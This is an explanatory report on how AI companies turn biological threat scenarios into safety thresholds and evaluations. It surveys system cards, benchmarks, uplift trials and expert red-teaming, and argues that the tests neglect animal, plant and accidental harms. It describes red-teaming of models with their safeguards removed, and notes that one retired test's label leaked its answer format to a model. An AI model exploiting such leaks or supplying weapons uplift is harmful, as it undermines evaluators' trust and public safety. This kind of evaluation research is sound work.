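# Gaps between AI safety tests and realistic biological threats

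## How a feared scenario becomes a test

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models could help someone cause harm with biology. Most of these tests are based on a scenario in which a person with little scientific training makes a weapon that harms people. Biologists and governments also count diseases of livestock and crops, damage to ecosystems, harm caused by skilled groups, and accidents as biological risks.

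Specialists disagree about whether the narrower focus is a blind spot or a sensible way to save resources. It results from a series of choices that companies make when they turn a feared scenario into a test, and many of those choices are on public record.

### What counts as a biological risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses a broad definition of biological risk from Filippa Lentzos and colleagues (2022). They define it as the risk that a biological event, such as the release of a biological agent, harms the health of people, other animals or the environment, which includes plants. The definition does not require intent, so it covers laboratory leaks as well as attacks, and it covers events of any size. Specialists divide prevention by cause into biosecurity, which protects against deliberate misuse, and biosafety, which protects against accidents.

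Governments reached this breadth in stages. Peppin and colleagues trace the rules from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which followed the use of such weapons in the First World War, to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. National rules for laboratories came later, some in response to attacks by small groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and others in response to natural outbreaks, including bird flu and Covid-19.

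Arms control and laboratory regulation routinely cover non-human pathogens, meaning organisms or viruses that cause disease mainly in animals or plants. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans holding biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that no peaceful use would justify. The ban isn't limited to agents that harm people, and member states have affirmed at review conferences that it applies to agents affecting humans, animals or plants. In the United States, the health and agriculture departments each keep a list of agents that laboratories must register to handle, and the agriculture department's list covers animal and plant diseases. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls, has one list for human and animal pathogens and another for plant pathogens.

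A treaty can forbid a whole class of conduct in one sentence, but a test needs particular tasks that somebody has to write and somebody else has to grade. No company could write tasks for everything the broad definition covers, so it has to select some.

### From threat model to safeguard

Choosing what to test begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what general route, with what means, and to whom or what. These details matter because help that greatly improves one person's chances of causing harm may be useless to another. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, has advised policymakers to assess scenarios and actors individually, since a safeguard that works in one case is unlikely to work in all of them.

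Peppin and colleagues found that most published work rests on two threat models. In one, a chatbot gives a would-be attacker information and helps with planning. In the other, the attacker designs something harmful using a biological AI tool, which is a model trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. In both, the AI helps with part of the process of getting from an intention to an idea, then to a living organism and its release, and the attacker still has to manage the rest.

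The company derives a capability threshold from the threat model. This is a level of model ability at which it has said it will test further or add safeguards. The ability is usually uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the AI model than with other available resources. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. They say such a policy should follow an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of protection has to reach a matching level, and a company that cannot manage this should pause development or deployment. They found the "if" part vague in practice. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition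 that an outsider could measure.

To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or help a person do. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. In red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of the model and then judge what they got. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with people who do not, either on paper or in a laboratory. Companies usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. They withhold some details because of an information hazard, the risk that publishing true information helps someone do harm.

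The last step is to apply safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the level it labels High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough for a reader to follow one scenario from description to test. Its February 2026 Risk Report describes individuals or small groups of modest means who attempt mass murder, and who might have far more victims if they had a known chemical or biological weapon. An AI model would contribute by raising novices, with at most basic scientific training and no specialist experience, to the level of experts. A model reaches the corresponding threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic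 technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use such weapons.

One test was a written uplift trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but no Claude model, while the other group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% in the control group and 63% among those with Claude Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53, and every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic had set its warning level at 2.8, so Opus 4 was below that level on this test. But Deloitte's red-teamers reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the task, and Anthropic concluded from all the evidence that it could no longer comfortably rule out the need for stronger protection, which it put in place.

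Anthropic therefore judged the "if" in the if-then rule on accumulated evidence rather than any single score. The protections, which Anthropic labels ASL-3, include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, vetting of customers who need exemptions, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic trains the filters on the uses identified in its threat models, so the feared scenario shapes these safeguards as well as the test.

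In February, Anthropic was still highly uncertain whether its best models met this threshold. By its August *Risk Report* (2026), it had decided to act as though they did, Webull reported.

Anthropic ran tests for its second biological threat model, in which a well-resourced team develops a novel weapon, before it had finished defining the scenario. In February the company wrote that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to such a team. The tests included general exercises in analysing biological data, and Anthropic treated the results as loose indications of risk. It later judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did not meet the threshold for novel weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, that judgement depended mostly on exercises with human testers,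 possibly with fewer than ten experts.

### Four kinds of threshold

A company can base its threshold on a model's level of ability or on other things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, distinguishes four options in its May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*.

A risk threshold is a numerical limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the company will accept. It is the most direct kind of threshold but the hardest to apply, because nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack with much confidence. A compute threshold is based on the amount of processing power used to train the model. This is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small specialised model may contain far more biological knowledge than a large one. The Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common kind for biology.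 Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and they track it better than processing power does.

The fourth kind is the outcome-based threshold. The company describes a scenario that ends in harm, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon with AI assistance, and asks how much the model would contribute to the harm. Of the four kinds, this one is most closely connected to a threat model. It also depends most on the choice of scenario, and the Forum concedes that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate.

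By May 2025, the Forum's members had converged on nearly the same wording. They asked whether a model could "significantly" help people with "limited scientific expertise" obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with "other available resources". The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and describes it as an emerging consensus.

"Significantly" has no agreed meaning in that sentence, so each developer decides for itself how much help is too much. "Other available resources" also needs a date, and the Forum left open which one to use. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used what was publicly available at the time of testing. With a moving baseline, each new model may look like a small step beyond the last even as the total help available grows. A fixed baseline avoids this, but every year it differs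 more from the resources people actually have.

The phrase "limited scientific expertise" defines the actor. The Forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. Several members also had thresholds for experts, up to and including small state programmes, but these varied more. Because information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles, such as gaining access to a laboratory, the Forum recommended using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

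The Forum suggested that a model may be near the threshold if it can help with ideas, materials, design or release, or can carry out biological research on its own. It advised companies to weigh this evidence together. It did not specify whom or what the imagined weapon would harm.

### Victims and actors in the company thresholds

Six member companies had biological thresholds in the Forum's compilation. The table gives their wording as of May 2025, except for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its own. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

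| Company | Who receives the help | The harm, as worded | Human victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not an expert in the subject | A "CBRN weapon" | Not specified |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not specified |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | A well-resourced team | Novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 | Implied by the comparison |
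| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | A "mass casualty event" | Yes |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Success at complex chemical and biological workflows | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Experts, medium-skilled and low-skilled people, in three tiers | A known or novel "CBRN threat" | Not specified |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | "Known biological or chemical threats" | Not specified |
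| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a "regulated or novel biological threat" | Implied by one example |

Only Google DeepMind wrote casualties into its threshold. OpenAI came close in its Critical level, where its example was something comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's top class, which the agency defines by danger to public health. However, the same threshold also covers a model that could produce a "regulated" biological threat without human help. Read literally, that could include animal and plant pathogens, since governments regulate those too. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) keeps CBRN as one of its four risk categories.

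In May 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold applied to help with any CBRN weapon. The 2026 version leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which depend more on access to materials than on knowledge, and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. That condition concerns the scale of the damage and does not specify that it must consist of deaths. The COVID-19 comparison in the higher threshold is similar. The pandemic killed millions of people, but when Anthropic discussed the pandemic's toll in February, it also cited estimates of trillions of dollars in lost economic output. A crop disease that caused a famine or an economic loss on that scale would fit the wording, though Anthropic may not have had crops in mind.

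Anthropic has also changed the actor in its higher threshold. In 2025 it wrote of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. It now asks whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people. Such a team is much more capable than the novice in the industry consensus, and the new wording shows that a company can write a fairly concrete threshold for skilled groups.

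### Two places where the scope can narrow

Google DeepMind's threshold itself limits the scope to mass casualty events. A disease that destroyed a country's cattle industry without making anyone ill would not qualify, so a tester working from the threshold would have no reason to look for it.

Under the broader thresholds, the narrowing can come later, when the company decides what to test. The February report from Anthropic is the clearest published case. Its threshold covers any chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The attackers in the accompanying threat model are people intent on mass murder. Then, in a note on priorities, Anthropic wrote that "for the time being" it was putting biological threats with pandemic potential first, because the expected harm is large even if few people ever try. The specialist tests it reported for known agents were mostly in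 virology. Each step is defensible on its own, and Anthropic explained its reasons, but the scenarios it ended up testing are a much smaller set than the threshold covers.

Turning a scenario into a test can also leave out some actors and causes. A threshold that concerns novices gives testers no reason to study what a trained microbiologist could do with the same model, which is why the extra tiers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic matter. Accidents are covered even less, because nearly all the thresholds concern a weapon or a threat. Those thresholds don't cover a well-meaning researcher who follows a chatbot's bad advice and infects a colleague. Anthropic acknowledges, in its discussion of novel weapons, that a weapons programme might release its product by accident, but the people in that scenario set out to build a weapon.

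An outsider can spot the first kind of narrowing by reading the policy. The second kind is harder to spot because the evidence is in system cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages and contain redactions. The remedies also differ. Google DeepMind would have to amend its threshold to cover livestock disease, while Amazon or Microsoft could add a livestock disease test without changing their policies.

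Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on categories of risk the companies have defined in advance, and that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks they have not yet identified. The wording of these policies has also begun to matter legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

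## What published evaluations cover and leave out

A company with a broadly worded threshold can still test only a few scenarios. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 show much of what they chose to test. The relevant details of each biological test are whom or what the imagined attack would harm, who would carry it out, which part of the attacker's work the test covers, and whether the result is public.

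None of the biological tests that OpenAI listed in September 2026 concerns harm to animals, plants or ecosystems. Most don't directly concern harm to people either, because they measure laboratory knowledge or skill at predicting how molecules and viruses behave. Potential victims appear only in the threat models behind these tests.

### How the industry sorts its tests

The Frontier Model Forum has published a taxonomy of biological tests for AI models, developed with experts from inside and outside its member companies. The taxonomy sorts tests by method and by subject. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies such as uplift trials.

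The evaluations cover four subjects. General scientific knowledge means biological facts and concepts, while scientific reasoning means research skills such as reviewing literature or reading graphs. Hazardous biological knowledge is the detailed know-how needed for a particular step in making a biological weapon. Tests of automated processes measure whether a model can carry out such steps itself. The Forum also uses the term "safeguard evaluation" for tests that a company runs after adding protections, to see how much harmful help the model still gives.

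The Forum lists six steps within hazardous knowledge: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. "Amplify" covers, for example, a manipulation campaign that worsens the social impact of an attack without changing its physical effects. The taxonomy therefore includes the public's reaction to an attack, but it has no category for the kind of victim. Victims appear only in the description of release, as "the targeted populations". That wording doesn't exclude animals, but a company could run a test in every category without considering a disease of livestock or crops, and checking its work against the taxonomy wouldn't reveal the gap. The taxonomy also leaves out accidents, because all six steps belong to a deliberate attack.

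The Forum presented the taxonomy as a first attempt. Its next step was to map threat models onto the categories, which it expected to help identify gaps in testing.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has a similar structure. It analyses each risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that enables it. The source corresponds to the actor and the ability to the stage of work, and again there is no heading for the victim. The laboratory says it focuses on threats to public health, national security and social stability, and a famine would threaten the last of these. But its two biological tasks were troubleshooting laboratory procedures and answering questions on hazardous biology. After testing 18 models, the laboratory could not rule out that most had passed its early-warning line for biological and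 chemical risks.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes each biological test separately. Four tests are for the High threshold, which concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and four are for the Critical threshold, which concerns an expert working on a new one. OpenAI sets a rough warning score for each test and treats a better result as a sign that the model may have the ability being tested.

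The High tests mostly concern troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has gone wrong. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It is probably the best-known public benchmark in this field. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning score at 31%, roughly the level that the best fifth of them reached. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

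ProtocolQA has 108 questions about serious errors in common published procedures. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it, below the warning score of 54%. TroubleshootingBench uses 52 procedures that scientists had carried out in their own laboratories and that are not available online. The model scored 48.4% on it, above the warning score of 36.4%.

OpenAI wrote the remaining High test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover things that people usually learn by doing the work or from somebody who has. OpenAI divides the process of creating a biological threat into five stages, and this is the only one of the four tests that it describes as covering them all. The model refused to answer many of the questions. It scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct answers, and the warning score was 80%.

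No novice took part in any of these tests. The model answered alone and OpenAI compared it with experts, so it is only an assumption that a novice might use the answers. It is even less clear whether the victims would be people, animals or plants. The scientists who supplied the procedures for TroubleshootingBench had doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering, all of which include people who work on animals and plants. These disciplines share many laboratory methods, so a high score probably carries over in part to work on animal or plant viruses. It is a much weaker guide to what a model knows about farms or fields, which none of the tests examines.

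The Critical tests concern design. In each one, OpenAI gave the model some laboratory measurements, asked it to predict others, and compared its predictions with the actual results. One test covers the outer shells of a type of virus used as a carrier in gene therapy, and another covers the effects of small changes to a human protein. In the third, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through a receptor protein found in mammals, using data from researchers who had tested 35 versions of the protein. In the fourth, it predicts which mutations will appear next in viruses that infect bacteria, tracked over a 30-day experiment.

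GPT-6 Astra fell short of the warning score on all four tests. On the coronavirus test, for example, its best result was 0.45 and the warning score was 0.75. OpenAI called several of these warning scores preliminary and set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It concluded from the four results that the model had not reached the Critical threshold.

All four tests are stand-ins for more dangerous work, and OpenAI explained how far each one is from a real threat. It wrote that the last test is "not directly threat relevant" because it involves viruses that infect bacteria "and not humans". That conclusion is reasonable, since few people would worry about a virus that kills only bacteria, but the explanation does not mention viruses that infect pigs or wheat. The coronavirus test uses viruses from bats and receptor proteins from mammals, but OpenAI does not discuss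 disease in the animals themselves.

OpenAI is still changing this set of tests. It retired two older design tests in the same system card, one of them partly because a label in the test software had revealed to some versions of the model that each question had a single right answer. It also plans to cover "additional risk pathways", which it did not name. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed the same four design tests, three of the four High tests or close versions of them, and a test called "Biorisk knowledge". OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind-6 for usefulness in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life sciences, so professional biologists are likely to use it, but its risk tests were almost the same as those for the general model.

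### New tests in November

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) lists "additional informational assessments" separately from the tests for High and Critical. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the descriptions of several new biological tests. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well a model can estimate whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent computational methods for problems such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI thinks this kind of scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that would be hard to anticipate.

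The firm Sequitur Research ran a third test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked alone in a simulated laboratory. The model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, and an attacker with access to one would be very different from the novice described in the High threshold. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would be worrying.

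The new test closest to an actual threat was a red-teaming exercise on ideas for new biological threats. OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model was weak at this task and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. It withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful insights.

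The choice of experts matters in an exercise like this because the prompts were open-ended and the testers judged the answers. Two specialists in pandemics are well placed to recognise a dangerous idea about human disease, but they may be less likely to ask about a crop disease or to see the significance of an answer about one.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers an unusually wide range of biological tests. Besides the written uplift trial on acquiring a weapon, it includes long virology tasks, virology questions with images, questions about biological weapons, a test about screening DNA orders, exercises in creative and computational biology, and two rounds of expert red-teaming. Anthropic also ran LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of general research skills.

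By April 2026 the list was shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported expert red-teaming, an uplift trial on virology procedures, another on a "catastrophic biology scenario", and two groups of automated tests. One group was for the threshold covering people with basic technical backgrounds, and the other was for the threshold covering novel weapons. Virology is the only branch of biology named in these titles. The catastrophic scenario could in principle involve crops, but Anthropic had written two months earlier that it was prioritizing threats with pandemic potential.

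Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), Anthropic tested it with teams that included experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Each participant worked on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

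None of the reports has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was poor at identifying which ideas were new, but concluded that it is highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis. Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not meet the threshold for novel weapons but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have met it.

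Outsiders can learn more about skilled teams from this exercise than from any of OpenAI's benchmarks, because real specialists used the model, but they can learn almost nothing about victims, since neither bacteriophages nor rare earths make people ill. Anthropic may well have chosen them for that reason. Asking 16 people to spend two days designing a pandemic would create the information the company is trying to keep from spreading. The same caution explains many of the stand-ins in OpenAI's tests, and it would also apply to a test on a serious livestock disease.

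### Outside testers and public benchmarks

SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release and uses several benchmarks of its own. One of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, is the only test discussed here whose title specifies the kind of victim. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% on it, about the same as its predecessor. Another SecureBio test, ReproBAIT, measures whether an AI agent can rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards reached 83% of the published performance.

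Outside testers sometimes publish more than the developer does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on OpenAI's next model, summarises the findings and links to a full technical report with methods and limitations. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a jump in biological ability. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. A tester with less than three weeks is likely to rely on existing benchmarks and would not have time to build a new one for plant disease.

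Academic benchmarks also concentrate on laboratory skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes ABC-Bench, which tests AI agents on DNA fragment design, DNA order screening and laboratory automation, and a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on parts of a virology workflow. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, measures how useful a model is for ordinary biology research and does not include an attacker. FutureHouse also wrote the questions that OpenAI adapted for ProtocolQA. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), by Li and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions to approximate hazardous knowledge.

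Much less is public about what Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute test. The Frontier Model Forum listed 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 that report or mention biological tests. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies, with some using more than one method. Two were from Google DeepMind, a model card for Gemini 1.5 and a paper on dangerous capabilities. Two were from the British institute, including a test of OpenAI's o1 that it ran jointly with its American counterpart. The list gives the method of each test but doesn't specify an actor or victim. Tests from 2024 are also a poor guide to what either organisation does now. Google DeepMind's threshold is better evidence, because it covers only mass-casualty events.

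The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official overview. More than 100 experts helped to prepare it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In the February edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They class biological and chemical risks as malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and manipulation. A laboratory accident caused by a model's bad advice would have to come under a different heading, such as the one on unreliable systems. The report can only cover tests that exist, and the tests that led companies to act in 2025 were about novices and weapons.

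### Coverage by victim, actor and stage

The table below lists these tests. "Not stated" means the public description does not specify the item. The actor is the kind of person the test is meant to represent, even if no such person took part.

| Test | Victim | Actor | Stage of work | Result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (OpenAI, SecureBio) | Not stated | Novice, in OpenAI's use | Laboratory troubleshooting | Yes |
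| ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) | Not stated | Novice | Laboratory troubleshooting | Yes |
| Gryphon Scientific questions (OpenAI) | Not stated | Novice | All five stages | Yes |
| Four design tests (OpenAI) | None; stand-ins | Expert | Design | Yes |
| Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench (Turner) | Not stated | Not stated | Research planning and methods | Turner gives no scores |
| Simulated laboratory (Turner) | None; harmless organisms | Model working alone | Laboratory work | Turner gives no scores |
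| Red-teaming on new threats (Turner) | People, judging by the choice of experts | Person without specialist knowledge | Ideas | Verdict only |
| Virology uplift trial (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated in its title | Laboratory procedures | Yes |
| Catastrophic scenario trial (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated in its title | Not stated in its title | Yes |
| Team exercise (Mowshowitz) | None; stand-ins | Expert team | Ideas and analysis | Yes |
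| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (OpenAI) | People | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| WMDP (Frontier Model Forum) | Not stated | Not stated | Hazardous knowledge | Yes |
| LAB-Bench (Frontier Model Forum) | None | Ordinary researcher | General research | Yes |
| ABC-Bench (Chan and colleagues) | Not stated | AI agent | DNA design and automation | Yes |
| Protocol and knowledge tests (Shanghai AI Lab) | Not stated | Not stated | Troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge | Yes |

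Only two rows specify a kind of victim, and in both it is people. No row covers harm to animals, plants or ecosystems, and none covers accidents. Actors vary more than the industry's consensus on novices would suggest, since there are tests for experts, teams and models working alone. No row covers a state programme or an insider, meaning someone who already has legitimate access to a laboratory.

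The tests with blanks in the victim column measure general laboratory skill. This skill matters whatever the victim, because someone who can't keep a virus alive in a dish is no danger to cattle or to people. But the tests would miss a model whose knowledge of animal or plant disease was stronger than its other abilities.

### Why a missing test may still exist

OpenAI does not publish some of its most relevant material. In planning its safeguards, it considered lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents, a far wider range of actors than its benchmarks cover. It then wrote three detailed scenarios for the High threshold, each with a different pathogen and actor, and used them to test its protections. It is developing four more for the Critical threshold. OpenAI has shown the first three to selected outsiders but withholds the scenarios from publication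 because they might be information hazards, so the public cannot tell whether any of the seven concern livestock or crops.

OpenAI held a two-day workshop on the Critical scenarios with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. It mentioned virologists, synthetic biologists and researchers who combine AI with biology, but no veterinarians, plant pathologists or ecologists. The list was not meant to be complete, and a virologist may know a great deal about animal disease, so this is only weak, indirect evidence that the scenarios leave out threats to animals and plants.

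A company can also protect against a risk that it has not tested separately. OpenAI uses examples that cover "a broad range of dangerous agents" to train its models to refuse dangerous requests, and it says its High safeguards cover many biological and chemical risks. Those examples may include animal and plant pathogens. If so, a model could refuse to help with these pathogens as it would with a human disease, even though no published test had measured its knowledge of them.

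Anthropic's documents also have gaps. The table of contents of its August risk report lists a section on the scope of its redactions, and its system cards leave out details of the scenarios behind the uplift trials. Government testing is even harder to see from outside. Institutes such as Britain's share some results with developers privately, and a classified test of agricultural threats would not appear in any public list.

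These are good reasons not to conclude that no company has ever tested a model on animal or plant disease, but secrecy is a weaker explanation for the pattern as a whole. OpenAI disclosed that it tests models on bat coronaviruses, and SecureBio used the words "human pathogen" in a benchmark's title. Disclosing that a test concerned livestock, with no further detail, would help an attacker very little. If such tests were common, at least a few would probably be mentioned in the public documents, so they are probably rare. The evidence for this is strongest for OpenAI's September tests, which the company described one by one, and weakest for Google DeepMind and the government institutes.

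## The case for concentrating on human epidemics

AI safety tests rarely cover animal and plant disease, possibly for good reason. Some biosecurity specialists want AI developers to start with the largest harms a model could contribute to, by which they mainly mean contagious human disease. They also worry that a broader scope would include a lot of ordinary biology.

### Lessons from laboratory oversight

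*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. It is mostly about biological AI tools, but much of it applies to chatbots too.

Testing a model for every accident or misuse it might contribute to, however small, would take enormous effort, so Pannu and colleagues prioritize harms that spread. A toxin or a non-contagious pathogen can kill many people, but they regard such harm as self-limiting. A contagious pathogen goes on infecting people, strains hospitals and may force governments into containment measures that do harm of their own. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety differs by giving more attention to common, less severe accidents.

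Biologists have spent decades working out which experiments are too risky, and Pannu and colleagues want AI developers to use the results. Research that somebody could directly misapply to threaten public health is usually called dual-use research of concern. A 2024 US government policy divided risky research into two categories. The first covers nine experimental outcomes that require a risk assessment, such as making a pathogen more virulent. The second covers four outcomes, all involving pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and has the highest priority for oversight. Pannu and colleagues matched each outcome with AI abilities that might help to produce it. They want tests for all these abilities, beginning with those matched to the second category.

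The other lesson Pannu and colleagues draw from laboratory oversight is to distrust lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow but adapt badly to new technology and can give a false sense of security. They also cite a National Academies panel, co-chaired by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, which concluded that trying to predict exactly how attackers will misuse biology is futile. They therefore recommend testing AI models for general abilities rather than for particular pathogens or attack scenarios.

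This advice only partly supports what companies do now. Most company tests assume a fairly specific attacker, which is the kind of prediction the panel thought futile. Pannu and colleagues also include "pandemic-like events in animals, plants or the environment" in their priority, so a disease that swept through the world's wheat would qualify in principle. But three of the four outcomes in their top category specify humans, so a company that worked through the list in order would still begin with human disease.

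The US rules have since changed. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that appears to cover all pathogens, not only those with pandemic potential, and that counts serious harm to agriculture as well as to people. According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the policy also bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said it could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

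Supporters of a narrow focus can point to those projects to argue against a broad rule. But the complaint in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) is about vague wording, which even some supporters of tighter regulation fear will cause confusion. A policy could avoid that problem and still include agriculture if it were worded precisely.

### An estimate for one scenario

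Pannu and colleagues argue for a priority but do not estimate the size of the risk. Righetti (2025) attempted an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation. He asked what a company's test results imply about the chance of an actual attack.

He considered only one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

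Righetti chose epidemics because of their death toll. He uses a historical average of about 300,000 deaths per epidemic. If AI raised the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point, the expected toll would rise by 1,500 deaths a year. Other biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count he cites. Reaching even 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten such attacks annually, each killing over 100 people. He makes an exception for a very large attack with a non-contagious agent, which could rival a pandemic but would probably need more resources than a lone attacker has.

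He chose lone attackers because AI could make the most difference to them. A well-equipped team that can already make a dangerous virus has less to gain from a chatbot than a novice does. The choice is reasonable if the question is what AI adds, though it could be criticized as a fixation on lone attackers.

The model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic

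| Factor | Meaning | Main evidence | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with enough education and money to try | US data on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered | Surveys and expert judgement | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles, including the police | Righetti's own judgement | Medium |
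| Radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Opinion polls and records of terrorism | Low |
| Escalation | Chance that a release causes an epidemic | Surveys and an earlier risk analysis | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | Expected toll once a disease takes off | Natural epidemics | High |

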